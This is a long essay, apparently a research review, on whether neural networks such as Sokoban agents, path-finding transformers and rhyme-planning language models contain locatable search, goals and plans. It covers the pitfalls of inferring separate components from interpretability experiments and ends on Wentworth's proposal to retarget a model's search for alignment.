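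A defender of the stronger claim could reply that path activations serve as an objective, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the highest one determines the plan. That is a reasonable use of "value", but it makes the objective inseparable from the search and rather messy. The team found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan is chosen for no apparent reason. An optimizer with a clean objective should respond to such details only if they affect how good the plans are.

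The search is also specific to one game. The definition doesn't require a mesa-optimizer to be general, but the narrowness limits what this example can teach about more capable systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the project that led to the Sokoban work, makes the same point about a simpler network, which learned from 9×9 mazes with their solutions marked and was then run on a 33×33 maze. It appeared to work by marking dead ends as negative and spreading the marks back to the nearest junction, until only the route between the endpoints remained. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but judges its range of goals too narrow to help much in studying more capable optimizers.

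The Sokoban network is a better example because it learned from reward instead of from marked solutions, and an agent acts on its plans. It can push boxes to targets wherever they are, but no one has shown that the same machinery can pursue any other goal. The same architecture also seems to plan differently when the game changes. In slides on their study, Bush and colleagues report evidence that a DRC trained on a simplified Pac-Man plans only forwards, over a varying distance. They also found preliminary signs of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence, which refines its plan from layer to layer.

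## Path-finding transformers and language models

The Sokoban network has a memory, so it can extend a route over several moves. A transformer makes only one pass through its layers for each output, which made NicholasKees and janus doubt that it could search well. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer to find paths in trees and worked out most of its method. The best-known experiments on language models concern rhyming verse, where a model might choose the rhyme before it writes the line.

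### Climbing a tree from the goal

The tree network has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. It reads and writes tokens, the pieces of text that language models work with. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree, then names a goal and the root, and the network has to write the path from the root to the goal. The goal is always a leaf, a node with nothing below it. The network learned from 150,000 trees with correct paths rather than from reward, and it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

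The difficulty comes at forks. The network has to choose the branch that contains the goal before it has written anything further down that branch. Take a small tree with six edges:

A→B, A→C, C→D, C→E, E→F, E→G

The root is A and the goal is G, so the first choice is between B and C. The network works backwards:

1. Layer 1 copies the upper node of every edge to the position of the lower node, so the two are stored together. It also copies G to the last position in the prompt, where the network makes its prediction.
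2. Layer 2 finds the edge that ends in G and copies E to the last position.
3. Layer 3 finds the edge that ends in E and copies C.
4. Layer 4 finds the edge that ends in C and copies A.

The residual stream at the last position now contains the chain G, E, C, A, which shows that C is the child of A that leads to G. After writing C, the network climbs from G again to choose between D and E. Layers 2 to 6 can each climb one edge, so this method covers paths of up to five edges.

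Brinkmann and colleagues tested it with causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching in which a correct hypothesis predicts no change. If the head in layer 3 passes on only the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that place. The team swapped the outputs and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

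$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$

where L is the prediction error (loss) and "random" means guessing uniformly. For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 100%.

This locates a process as well as stored information, because each step of the climb has a known layer. But every node in a tree has only one parent, so the path up from the goal never forks and the climb involves no search among alternatives. The climb also takes up most of the network's depth. Like the Sokoban network, this one has no second task that could show whether the process is separable.

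### Paths longer than the network is deep

When the goal is more than five edges away, the network also uses what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which are positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas. The same heads climb from other nodes at these positions, and the network then joins the resulting paths. If the last position holds the path from X to the goal and a register holds the path from W to X, copying the register's path to the last position gives a path from W to the goal.

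A probe read these partial paths from the registers with an F1 score of 92.8%. Overwriting the registers after layer 4 with values from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little on paths of five, but it substantially impaired performance on longer ones. The registers therefore hold plan information that the network uses. This is closer to search than the simple climb is, because the network prepares several partial paths and only some of them turn out to connect.

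The predictions for long paths depended on both the registers and a rule in the last two layers, which raise the scores of the current node's children unless they are leaves. In the small tree, this rule would favour C over B without any information about where G is. The heads in these layers climb the tree when the path is short and apply the rule when it is long, so neither description of them holds for all inputs.

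The main analysis covers one network and only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards. A preliminary look at other edge orders suggested similar mechanisms with different registers.

### Larger graphs and other methods

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) gives some evidence that networks other than that one also join partial paths. It found that an algorithm of this kind explained almost all examples in transformers trained to search graphs. But the transformers learned the algorithm only from a suitable mix of training examples, and they struggled on larger graphs regardless of model size, even when they could write out intermediate steps.

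A transformer's depth is one limit on how long a chain it can follow. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to follow chains of facts. It got every three-step chain right, but only 46.1% of four-step chains and 25.1% of five-step chains. The paper's theory predicts roughly this pattern. A transformer with L layers should manage any chain shorter than $2^{L-1}$ steps, and some chains of up to $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps if the facts come in a favourable order. For three layers, the limits are three and four steps. For six layers, the first formula gives 31 steps, far more than following one edge per layer would allow, because joining two stored paths can double their length.

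A model that writes out its steps needs less depth. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to find tree paths by writing out its steps, with some heads following the path and others tracking the stage. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which is search in the full sense because it follows one branch to its end before trying another. But their proof assumes carefully chosen training data, so it shows that training can produce this kind of search, not that ordinary trained networks contain it.

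*Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to find shortest paths does so by comparing distances between its internal representations of the edges. Some other path-finding transformers work backwards layer by layer, so researchers can't infer a model's method from its task.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team broke the model's computation into features, much as Lin and colleagues did with the chess network BT4. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token between the two lines, which suggests that the model had candidate rhymes before it began the second line, rather than looking for one only when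 it reached the end.

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" (recounted in Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*). The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. The team also inserted features for words unrelated to the poem, such as "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the one poem where the team varied the position of the intervention, the intervention worked only at the newline.

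These experiments locate a stored plan, but only in the sense of a word that the line will end with. They don't locate the process that chooses between "rabbit" and "habit". The features also aren't a dedicated planning component, since they represent the same words in other contexts. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* two limits that matter for anyone repeating the work, which are that the original team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems and that it did not publish the strength of its interventions.

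### Testing the newline in other models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The model produced a line ending in "a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, so by the team's criteria the model was improvising.

Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families in *Where's the Plan?*. Probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the newline, and this signal grew with model size. They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme, at either the last word of the first line or the newline, and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme. The table gives results for patching every layer at once.

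| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the newline. The other models relied on the word they had to rhyme with, even though a probe could find the rhyme at the newline in the largest of them.

Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 of Gemma 3 27B carry information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Patching only what these heads carry from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, while overwriting the whole residual stream at the best single layer changed it in 63%. Patching any one head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect. The five heads are a localized route for information about the rhyme, but they are not a mechanism for choosing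 words. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the uncertainty range for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a similar result about position by steering 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For two groups of rhymes, s and t, they averaged the activations over lines ending in each and added

$v = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_s)$

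to a single token. Adding this vector at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. At the newline, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than several of the models that ignored the newline.

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in these models. Steering at the last word only weakly supports this, because that word determines the rhyme. Altering its representation may have much the same effect as replacing the word in the prompt, and a model that improvised would respond in the same way.

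*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that the Anthropic result had replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, inserting a feature for a new rhyme worked at only one position. But that was the last token before the rhyme, where the model had nothing left to plan, and a correction in July 2026 withdrew the claim about the position.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin let the models write the whole line and intervened at the newline, collecting 8,640 lines. In one set on Gemma 2 2B, the inserted word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. For example, inserting "around" produced "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", as the poem already required. The intervention clearly influenced the next word, but it did not make the model plan to end the line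 with the inserted word.

The features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also patched the newline's entire residual stream in Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that differed only in the word to rhyme with. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes it unlikely that the small model stores its rhyme plan at the newline. Jacopin presents the finding as a limit on how far the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku extends, and it doesn't refute that result, since Haiku is far larger.

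### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

A model that plans a rhyme should also choose earlier words that lead up to it. Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to supply the missing word. Without the first line, the model could infer the rhyme only from the rest of the second line. All the models supplied a word from the right rhyme group more often than chance, and they recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as often as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

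Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found much less of this in the Qwen3 family. When they steered the features for rhyming sounds at the end of the first line toward a new rhyme, models with 8 to 14 billion parameters produced that rhyme about 40% of the time. But with steering still on, the words a model had written under steering made the new rhyme no more likely than its original words did. They conclude that the models represent a rhyme in advance but rarely build the line around it.

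The two tests may disagree because one is more sensitive. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering already indicates which rhyme to use, so a small contribution from the earlier words could go unnoticed. Maar and colleagues removed that information, so their test can detect a smaller contribution, but their result doesn't show that the earlier words matter much when the first line is present.

Planning over a shorter distance is easier to demonstrate. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made Qwen3 14B less likely to write "an", and multiplying them by five helped smaller models that had wrongly chosen "a". The effect was almost absent when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is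 the default. Here the stored word affects the model's output only one token in advance.

Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B mixed planning and improvisation when writing short programs. In one program, suppressing a feature for the later token "1" made the model close a bracket early, so it never wrote the instruction to sort by the second item. The examples are less convincing as evidence of where plans form. In another program, the earliest "planning" feature was in the first layer, on the word "find" in the problem statement, before the model had processed most of the task. Suppressing that feature may have disrupted the model's processing of the problem rather than a plan.

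The parts involved also depend on the task. In Gemma 2 9B, two heads carry much of the rhyme information to later words. Replacing their outputs with those from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions, and a different head mattered more. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe planning in Qwen3 as piecemeal, with no single circuit for all tasks. As with the pathways for different chess moves, finding the parts used for one plan doesn't identify a general planner.

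### A language model finding its way through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights, as it moved towards a goal square in grid environments measuring from 7×7 to 15×15 squares. The model received each grid as text and could write out its reasoning before every move.

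A small neural network, used as a probe on activations from just before the model began reasoning, correctly identified about 70% of squares as wall, open floor, agent or goal. In a setting where this kind of probe reached 75.7%, a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The small network's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. The map was harder to decode from the activations after the model had reasoned.

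The team also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in at most 7.3% of cases. That is well above the 0.1% expected from random guesses, but this baseline is too easy to beat. Routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder that found the first move and repeated it would also do better than chance.

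It is also unclear whether the model had computed these moves. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a language model may instead have stored relations from which possible futures follow. The decoder may also have worked out the moves itself. Arghal and colleagues tried to check this by comparing decoders of different sizes. If the decoders were solving the grids themselves, the largest should have been consistently the best, but it was not. This is reasonable evidence that the decoder did not compute all the moves, but a smaller decoder could still do part of the computation.

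The decoded map helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. But across all moves, the agent's choices matched the best route on the true grid about 87% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the decoded grid. The probe therefore missed information that the agent used.

In preliminary patching experiments, the team replaced the model's activations with activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes worked did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the team patched all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. Patching the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and patching the token before the action is close to changing its answer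 directly. The team therefore found information about the goal and upcoming moves with the probes, but the patching did not locate a stored goal or plan that the agent uses, or the process that turns a goal into a plan.

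## Whether a concentrated signal shows a separate component

Channel 55 in the maze-solver, the attention head L12H12 in Leela and the five rhyme heads in Gemma 3 27B all have large effects for their size. It is tempting to infer that each belongs to a component with a job of its own. The inference starts from an observation, that changing the part alters the behaviour much more than changing comparable parts does. Getting from there to a separable component takes four assumptions:

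1. The part matters because it performs the function, and not because it delivers something the function needs.
2. No other part can perform the function in its place.
3. The effect holds on inputs in general, including inputs unlike those that revealed the part.
4. The intervention reveals what the network normally does, and doesn't make it do something new.

Any of these assumptions can be false even if the observation is true. The clearest examples come from language models, where researchers have tested the assumptions on simple facts and sentences.

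### Parts that only carry an input

If one channel of a maze-solver passed the cheese's position to the layers that work out the route, zeroing it would ruin the mouse's route-finding in every maze, even though the channel computes no routes. L12H12 may likewise only relay information, because the square of the future move already matters before the head passes anything on.

A part can be important without carrying information. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities with two options each. Setting 12 chosen neurons (single activations inside the MLPs) to zero cut the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about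 other capitals left the preference unchanged. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, so they could hardly have carried information about which city was right. The model depended on a constant signal, and removing it by zeroing made the neurons look as if they helped to recall capitals. Patching in the chess network and resampling in the maze-solver are less prone to this error, because they replace activations with values that the network produces on other inputs.

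Testing a part on a second task helps show whether it has a particular job. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) used half of a set of word-copying examples to choose five of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the other half to test them. Removing one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. None of 1,000 random sets of five did as much damage. However, four of the five heads were in the first two layers, and all later layers can use their output.

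Huang therefore compared the damage to copying with the damage to arithmetic. Disabling the five heads did more extra damage to copying than disabling most random sets of heads, but about 8% of the random sets matched them, and 27% did in a larger rerun. There is strong evidence that these heads matter for copying, but little evidence that they are specialised for it. Arithmetic was an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, although Huang also measured probabilities.

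### Two parts that can replace each other

Suppose two parts of a maze-solver, A and B, each compute that the way to the cheese is east, and the mouse goes east if either part signals east.

| Parts removed | Does the mouse go east? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| A and B | No |

An experimenter who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. Let Δ be 1 if a removal stops the mouse going east and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction between the parts is

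$\Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B) = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$

so the whole effect lies in the combination. Testing combinations quickly becomes expensive. Leela has 360 attention heads, which make 64,620 pairs and about 7.7 million groups of three.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a real case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with the name that occurs only once. Three connections formed a path from the input, through an MLP and an attention head, to the output. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. This case is messier than A and B because the connections must also contribute in ways other than as links in one chain. If they mattered only as links, cutting a second would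 do no more damage than cutting the first.

Other parts of a network sometimes take over a component's role only after it is damaged. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that required it to recall a fact. They calculated how much each layer added directly to the score of the predicted word, and they measured how far the score fell when they swapped the layer's output for outputs from other prompts. In most layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. It should have fallen by at least that much, because the swap also deprives later layers of the original output.

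Later layers compensated when the team disabled an attention layer. Another attention layer further on often added more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it by less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that had been adding 10 points would lower the score by only 3, and an experimenter would underestimate the layer's contribution by more than a factor of three.

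Only the growth of the other attention layer resembles a backup taking over. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs, which were removing less. Nobody knows why the effect exists. One earlier suggestion was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

### Effects that depend on the chosen inputs

In another experiment, Yavuz gave three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate answer, such as Simba. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one. Overwriting the same neurons still worked when Yavuz rephrased the question, but it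 had much weaker effects on questions about other subjects. Someone who tested only rephrasings might have concluded that these neurons handle two-step questions in general.

Mixing different inputs can also make connections seem indispensable when no single type of input requires them. A circuit is a set of components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour without the rest of the network. When Chen and colleagues excluded their three connections from the search for circuits, they could no longer find an accurate one for the name task. But when they split the sentences by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each order without those connections.

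The average results for Leela have a similar weakness. L12H12 came out far ahead of the other heads on a set of puzzles that were mostly sacrifices of one form, but Cruz found no leading head in two of the other sets.

### Edits that succeed in the wrong place

Researchers often confirm where a model stores something by changing that part of the model and checking that the behaviour changes to match. Hase and colleagues tested this practice in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, states correctly. To locate a fact, they disturbed the model's representation of the fact's subject until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer at a time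 to make the model state a false version of the fact.

How well an edit worked in a layer was almost unrelated to the size of the restoration effect there. If edits work by overwriting the stored fact, they should work best in the layers where restoration had the largest effect. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the measured location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%. Outside the last layer, edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average, which left little variation for the location to explain. This also means that a successful edit is weak confirmation of where a fact is stored, since it would have succeeded in almost any layer. Erasing or strengthening facts gave similar results. Location helped most in an artificial task designed to resemble the locating procedure, but it still explained only an extra 3% of the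 variation.

Hase and colleagues argue that where a network carries information is a different question from where best to change it. They don't conclude that the locations were wrong.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed one way in which an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. Take a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and

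$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$

The unit h₁ holds the input but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so h₃ alone determines it. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An experimenter then patches in activations from an input of 3, which are (3, 0, 3), but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The patch splits the difference of 2 in h₁ evenly between the two units, so the hidden values become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2h₂ + h₃ = 3. The direction appears to carry the input, although the network never uses it. Patching both units completely would expose the mistake, because the hidden values would be (3, 0, 1) and the output would stay at 1.

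The team found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the name task. They searched one MLP layer for the direction that best shifted the model towards the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, yet patching the whole layer slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. They suggest that some successful edits to a model's factual knowledge also work by activating a path that the network doesn't normally use.

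This illusion is mainly a risk when researchers find a direction by optimizing for an effect. It is less likely to explain the cheese channels, which normally vary with the cheese's position and also affected the mouse when Mini and colleagues overwrote them with ordinary values.

Coding errors can also lead researchers to the wrong heads. Huang audited an existing program for ablating single heads and found that it zeroed values only after the layer had mixed all its heads together. None of the five heads that the program ranked highest were in the correct top five.

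### Comparing with random parts

Wang and Veitch (2025) showed in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that even a comparison with random parts can be unfair. They studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads and used probes to pick the 16 that best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Adding a simple vector at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same method at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference may not mean that the 16 heads are special, because the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head where the probe did badly probably got a poor vector too.

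Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random heads often did as well as the located ones, and both came close to the result of training across all the heads. When they tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, each of five was enough on its own.

A trained edit is much more powerful than the single value that Mini and colleagues wrote into channel 55. It may install truthful behaviour rather than use something already there, so the result doesn't show that all steering is uninformative, only that a successful edit is weak evidence unless the same effort fails elsewhere. Bush and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Sokoban and found that random vectors also sometimes sent the agent along the intended route.

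Located parts can pass a stricter comparison. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tests a model that takes both images and text. It compares each located set of 100 attention heads with 20 random sets from the same layers and 20 more with similar attention to the image. For two of the selection methods, seven of the eight located sets mattered more than every random set.

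### Several circuits for one behaviour

Different circuits in a network can each reproduce the same behaviour, so finding one does not establish that it is the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each reproduced this behaviour perfectly. Larger networks allowed more explanations, while networks that had to learn several functions at once allowed fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

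Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by finding one circuit and then penalizing the search for reusing its connections. They found two circuits for the name task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both were right every time. The circuits shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, or about 4.1%.

They argue that the model contains several working mechanisms, all active in normal operation. Their figures make this kind of redundancy doubtful. When they removed one circuit and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to about 46%, although about 93% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. If the other circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept accuracy high. It may need the 96 connections it shared with the removed circuit, or it may work only when the rest of the network is silent, as it was during the search for circuits.

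Circuits that look different can also be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. A core of connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. The method can detect a real difference, as it did in small transformers that the team had trained to follow two separate rules.

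The choice of method also matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit for the name task that passes both of the toolkit's faithfulness tests but shares no attention heads with the circuit researchers usually cite. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, faithfulness scores depended on the researcher's choices as well as on the circuit. A located circuit may therefore be a real part of how a network works, but not the only part researchers could reasonably have identified.

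### Locations that come from the architecture

Convolution partly explains why the maze network's map of the cheese lines up with the board, and why a Sokoban square's future pushes can be read at that square. Each filter covers only a small area, so information about a square starts at that square, and moving it elsewhere takes extra steps. A map that lines up with the board is therefore probably the easiest arrangement to learn. In a fully connected layer, the same information could be anywhere. The Sokoban network's division of pushes by direction is more informative, because nothing in the architecture requires separate channels for pushing a box right and pushing it down.

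Leela's output stage reads only a move's source and target squares, so information from other squares can affect the knight's move to g6 only if attention carries it to one of those two. Some heads would therefore link other squares to g6 even if the network used only rules of thumb. The architecture doesn't explain why h4 is so important before any piece has moved there, or why a single head carries so much of the information, so these results need an explanation in terms of what the network learned.

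A useful check is to apply the same method to an untrained network with the same architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs. It collects similar false alarms in AI, where probes and methods for finding circuits have produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Jenner and colleagues' probes pass this check because they did far better on the trained chess network than on a random one, but the paper itself calls this a low bar. A random network can't play chess, so the difference could reflect other things that a strong player learns rather than look-ahead. A better comparison would be a network of the same design that plays well without looking ahead, if researchers could train one.

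### Starting from the function

Most of these experiments begin with a part and try to work out what it does. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, began with a function and looked for the weights it needs. They worked with weights because they regard units as mere "wires", which different computations can share. They froze a trained network and gave each weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero. They then trained only the switches, to minimize

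$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$

where L is the error on the chosen task and a higher lᵢ makes the network more likely to keep weight i. The penalty α switches off whatever the task doesn't need. The pattern of switches is called a mask, and the weights it keeps are the module for that task. Inverting the mask removes the module and leaves everything else.

In one experiment, a recurrent network learned to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums.

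| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Module for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except that module | 2% | 100% |
| Module for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| Everything except that module | 99% | 2% |

This is a double dissociation, cleaner than any in the game-playing agents, but both modules do addition. The network learned it twice because the numbers entered and left through different units. When another network had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output and fewer in between. Across these experiments, weight sharing depended more on where data entered and left than on how similar the calculations were.

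Csordás and colleagues found the same tendency in other networks, which specialized readily but seldom reused a module. In image classifiers, removing the weights needed for only one class sharply reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected the others. Networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions used extra weights for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules covered every combination.

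If planning is similar, a network is more likely to learn several overlapping route-finders than one that serves every goal. The Sokoban network is consistent with this. Convolution and recurrence force it to extend paths with the same kernels on every square and at every step. But where the architecture allows duplication, each layer has its own copy of the plan and each direction has its own kernels.

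Masks have the same limitation as the circuits of Chen and colleagues. The weights a mask identifies can perform a task alone, but the complete network may perform it differently. Applying masks to search would also require two tasks that differ only in whether they need search, such as Sokoban levels with one possible route and levels with several.

### The best case for the inference

The inference is much stronger when unrelated methods locate the signal in the same place. Makelov and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small. They searched the residual stream for a direction that encodes the order of the names in the prompt, and they also calculated one from the way later attention heads choose between the names. Patching along either direction reversed the model's average preference, so that it somewhat favoured the wrong name over the right one. The direction found by the search still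 had this effect after they removed the part that later layers could least use. The calculation did not rely on the model's final answers, so its success supports the search result.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods can share an error. The probes and vectors in Wang and Veitch's experiment agreed because both came from the same activations. Patching, ablation and probing are different methods, but when they are used on the same filtered chess puzzles, their results all depend on which puzzles were chosen.

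Among the agents, the Sokoban network offers the best case for a separate component. Probes, memory wipes and edits all point to the path channels, and four other networks developed similar ones. The kernels between these channels explain how a route grows and retreats, so the channels do more than carry a signal. The explanation also holds beyond the training levels, since the network could plan on a far larger board when its kernels were slightly strengthened. Together, these results make it very unlikely that the path channels only appear to build the plan.

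This is evidence that researchers have found the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism is separate from the rest of the network. The best second ability to test is choosing which box to move first, because the known kernels don't explain it. Removing the right channels might disrupt that choice while leaving the agent able to find routes for single boxes. The reverse would be harder to show, because an agent that can't find routes can't move its boxes in any order.

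## Using located goals and plans to predict or redirect an agent

A located mechanism could be useful even if it isn't a separate component. Someone inspecting an agent might read its goal or plan to predict its next actions, or overwrite it to make the agent do something else. Watching the agent's behaviour is easier, but *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formally describes a limit to this approach. Two agents with different internal models of the world can behave identically in every situation an observer has seen and still choose differently once the environment changes. The paper calls an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Weak predictability is enough for safety when the observer can rule out every dangerous decision. Looking inside the agent might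 allow an observer to rule out more decisions.

### Retargeting the search

The most ambitious use of a located search comes from John Wentworth. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed to "retarget the search" in three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for the objective that people want it to have, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the model's search process.
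3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve this objective.

Retargeting would let engineers write the mesa-objective themselves. This would remove the mismatch between mesa-objective and reward that worried Hubinger and colleagues, but engineers would still have to choose a good objective.

The proposal depends on three assumptions. Wentworth states the first and third, and the second follows from the plan to set the search's input.

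- **A general search process.** The model contains a process that accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for it.
- **A compact place for the target.** The search takes its target from something small enough for engineers to find and overwrite.
- **A shared language for targets.** The model has a concept that matches the chosen objective, in a form that the search can use. Wentworth expects this because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds in the same environment arrive at much the same concepts.

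Wentworth thinks engineers would probably have to build the target from the model's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and repeat the edit during training while the search was still forming. Wentworth would not rely on the method for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, but the method remains the last step of Wentworth's overall programme in *The Plan* (2025).

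### Can a search change its goal and keep its heuristics?

In the forum discussion, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people worry about would contain a search of this kind, because searching takes far more computation than following heuristics. He argued that a model might consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but the result would depend mostly on how it decided which plans to consider. If a mouse's heuristics propose only routes to the top-right corner, making it choose the route that ends nearest the cheese won't help much.

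Wentworth replied that good search methods can derive their heuristics from the problem. A standard example is A*, a path-finding algorithm that always explores next from the square n with the lowest value of

$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$

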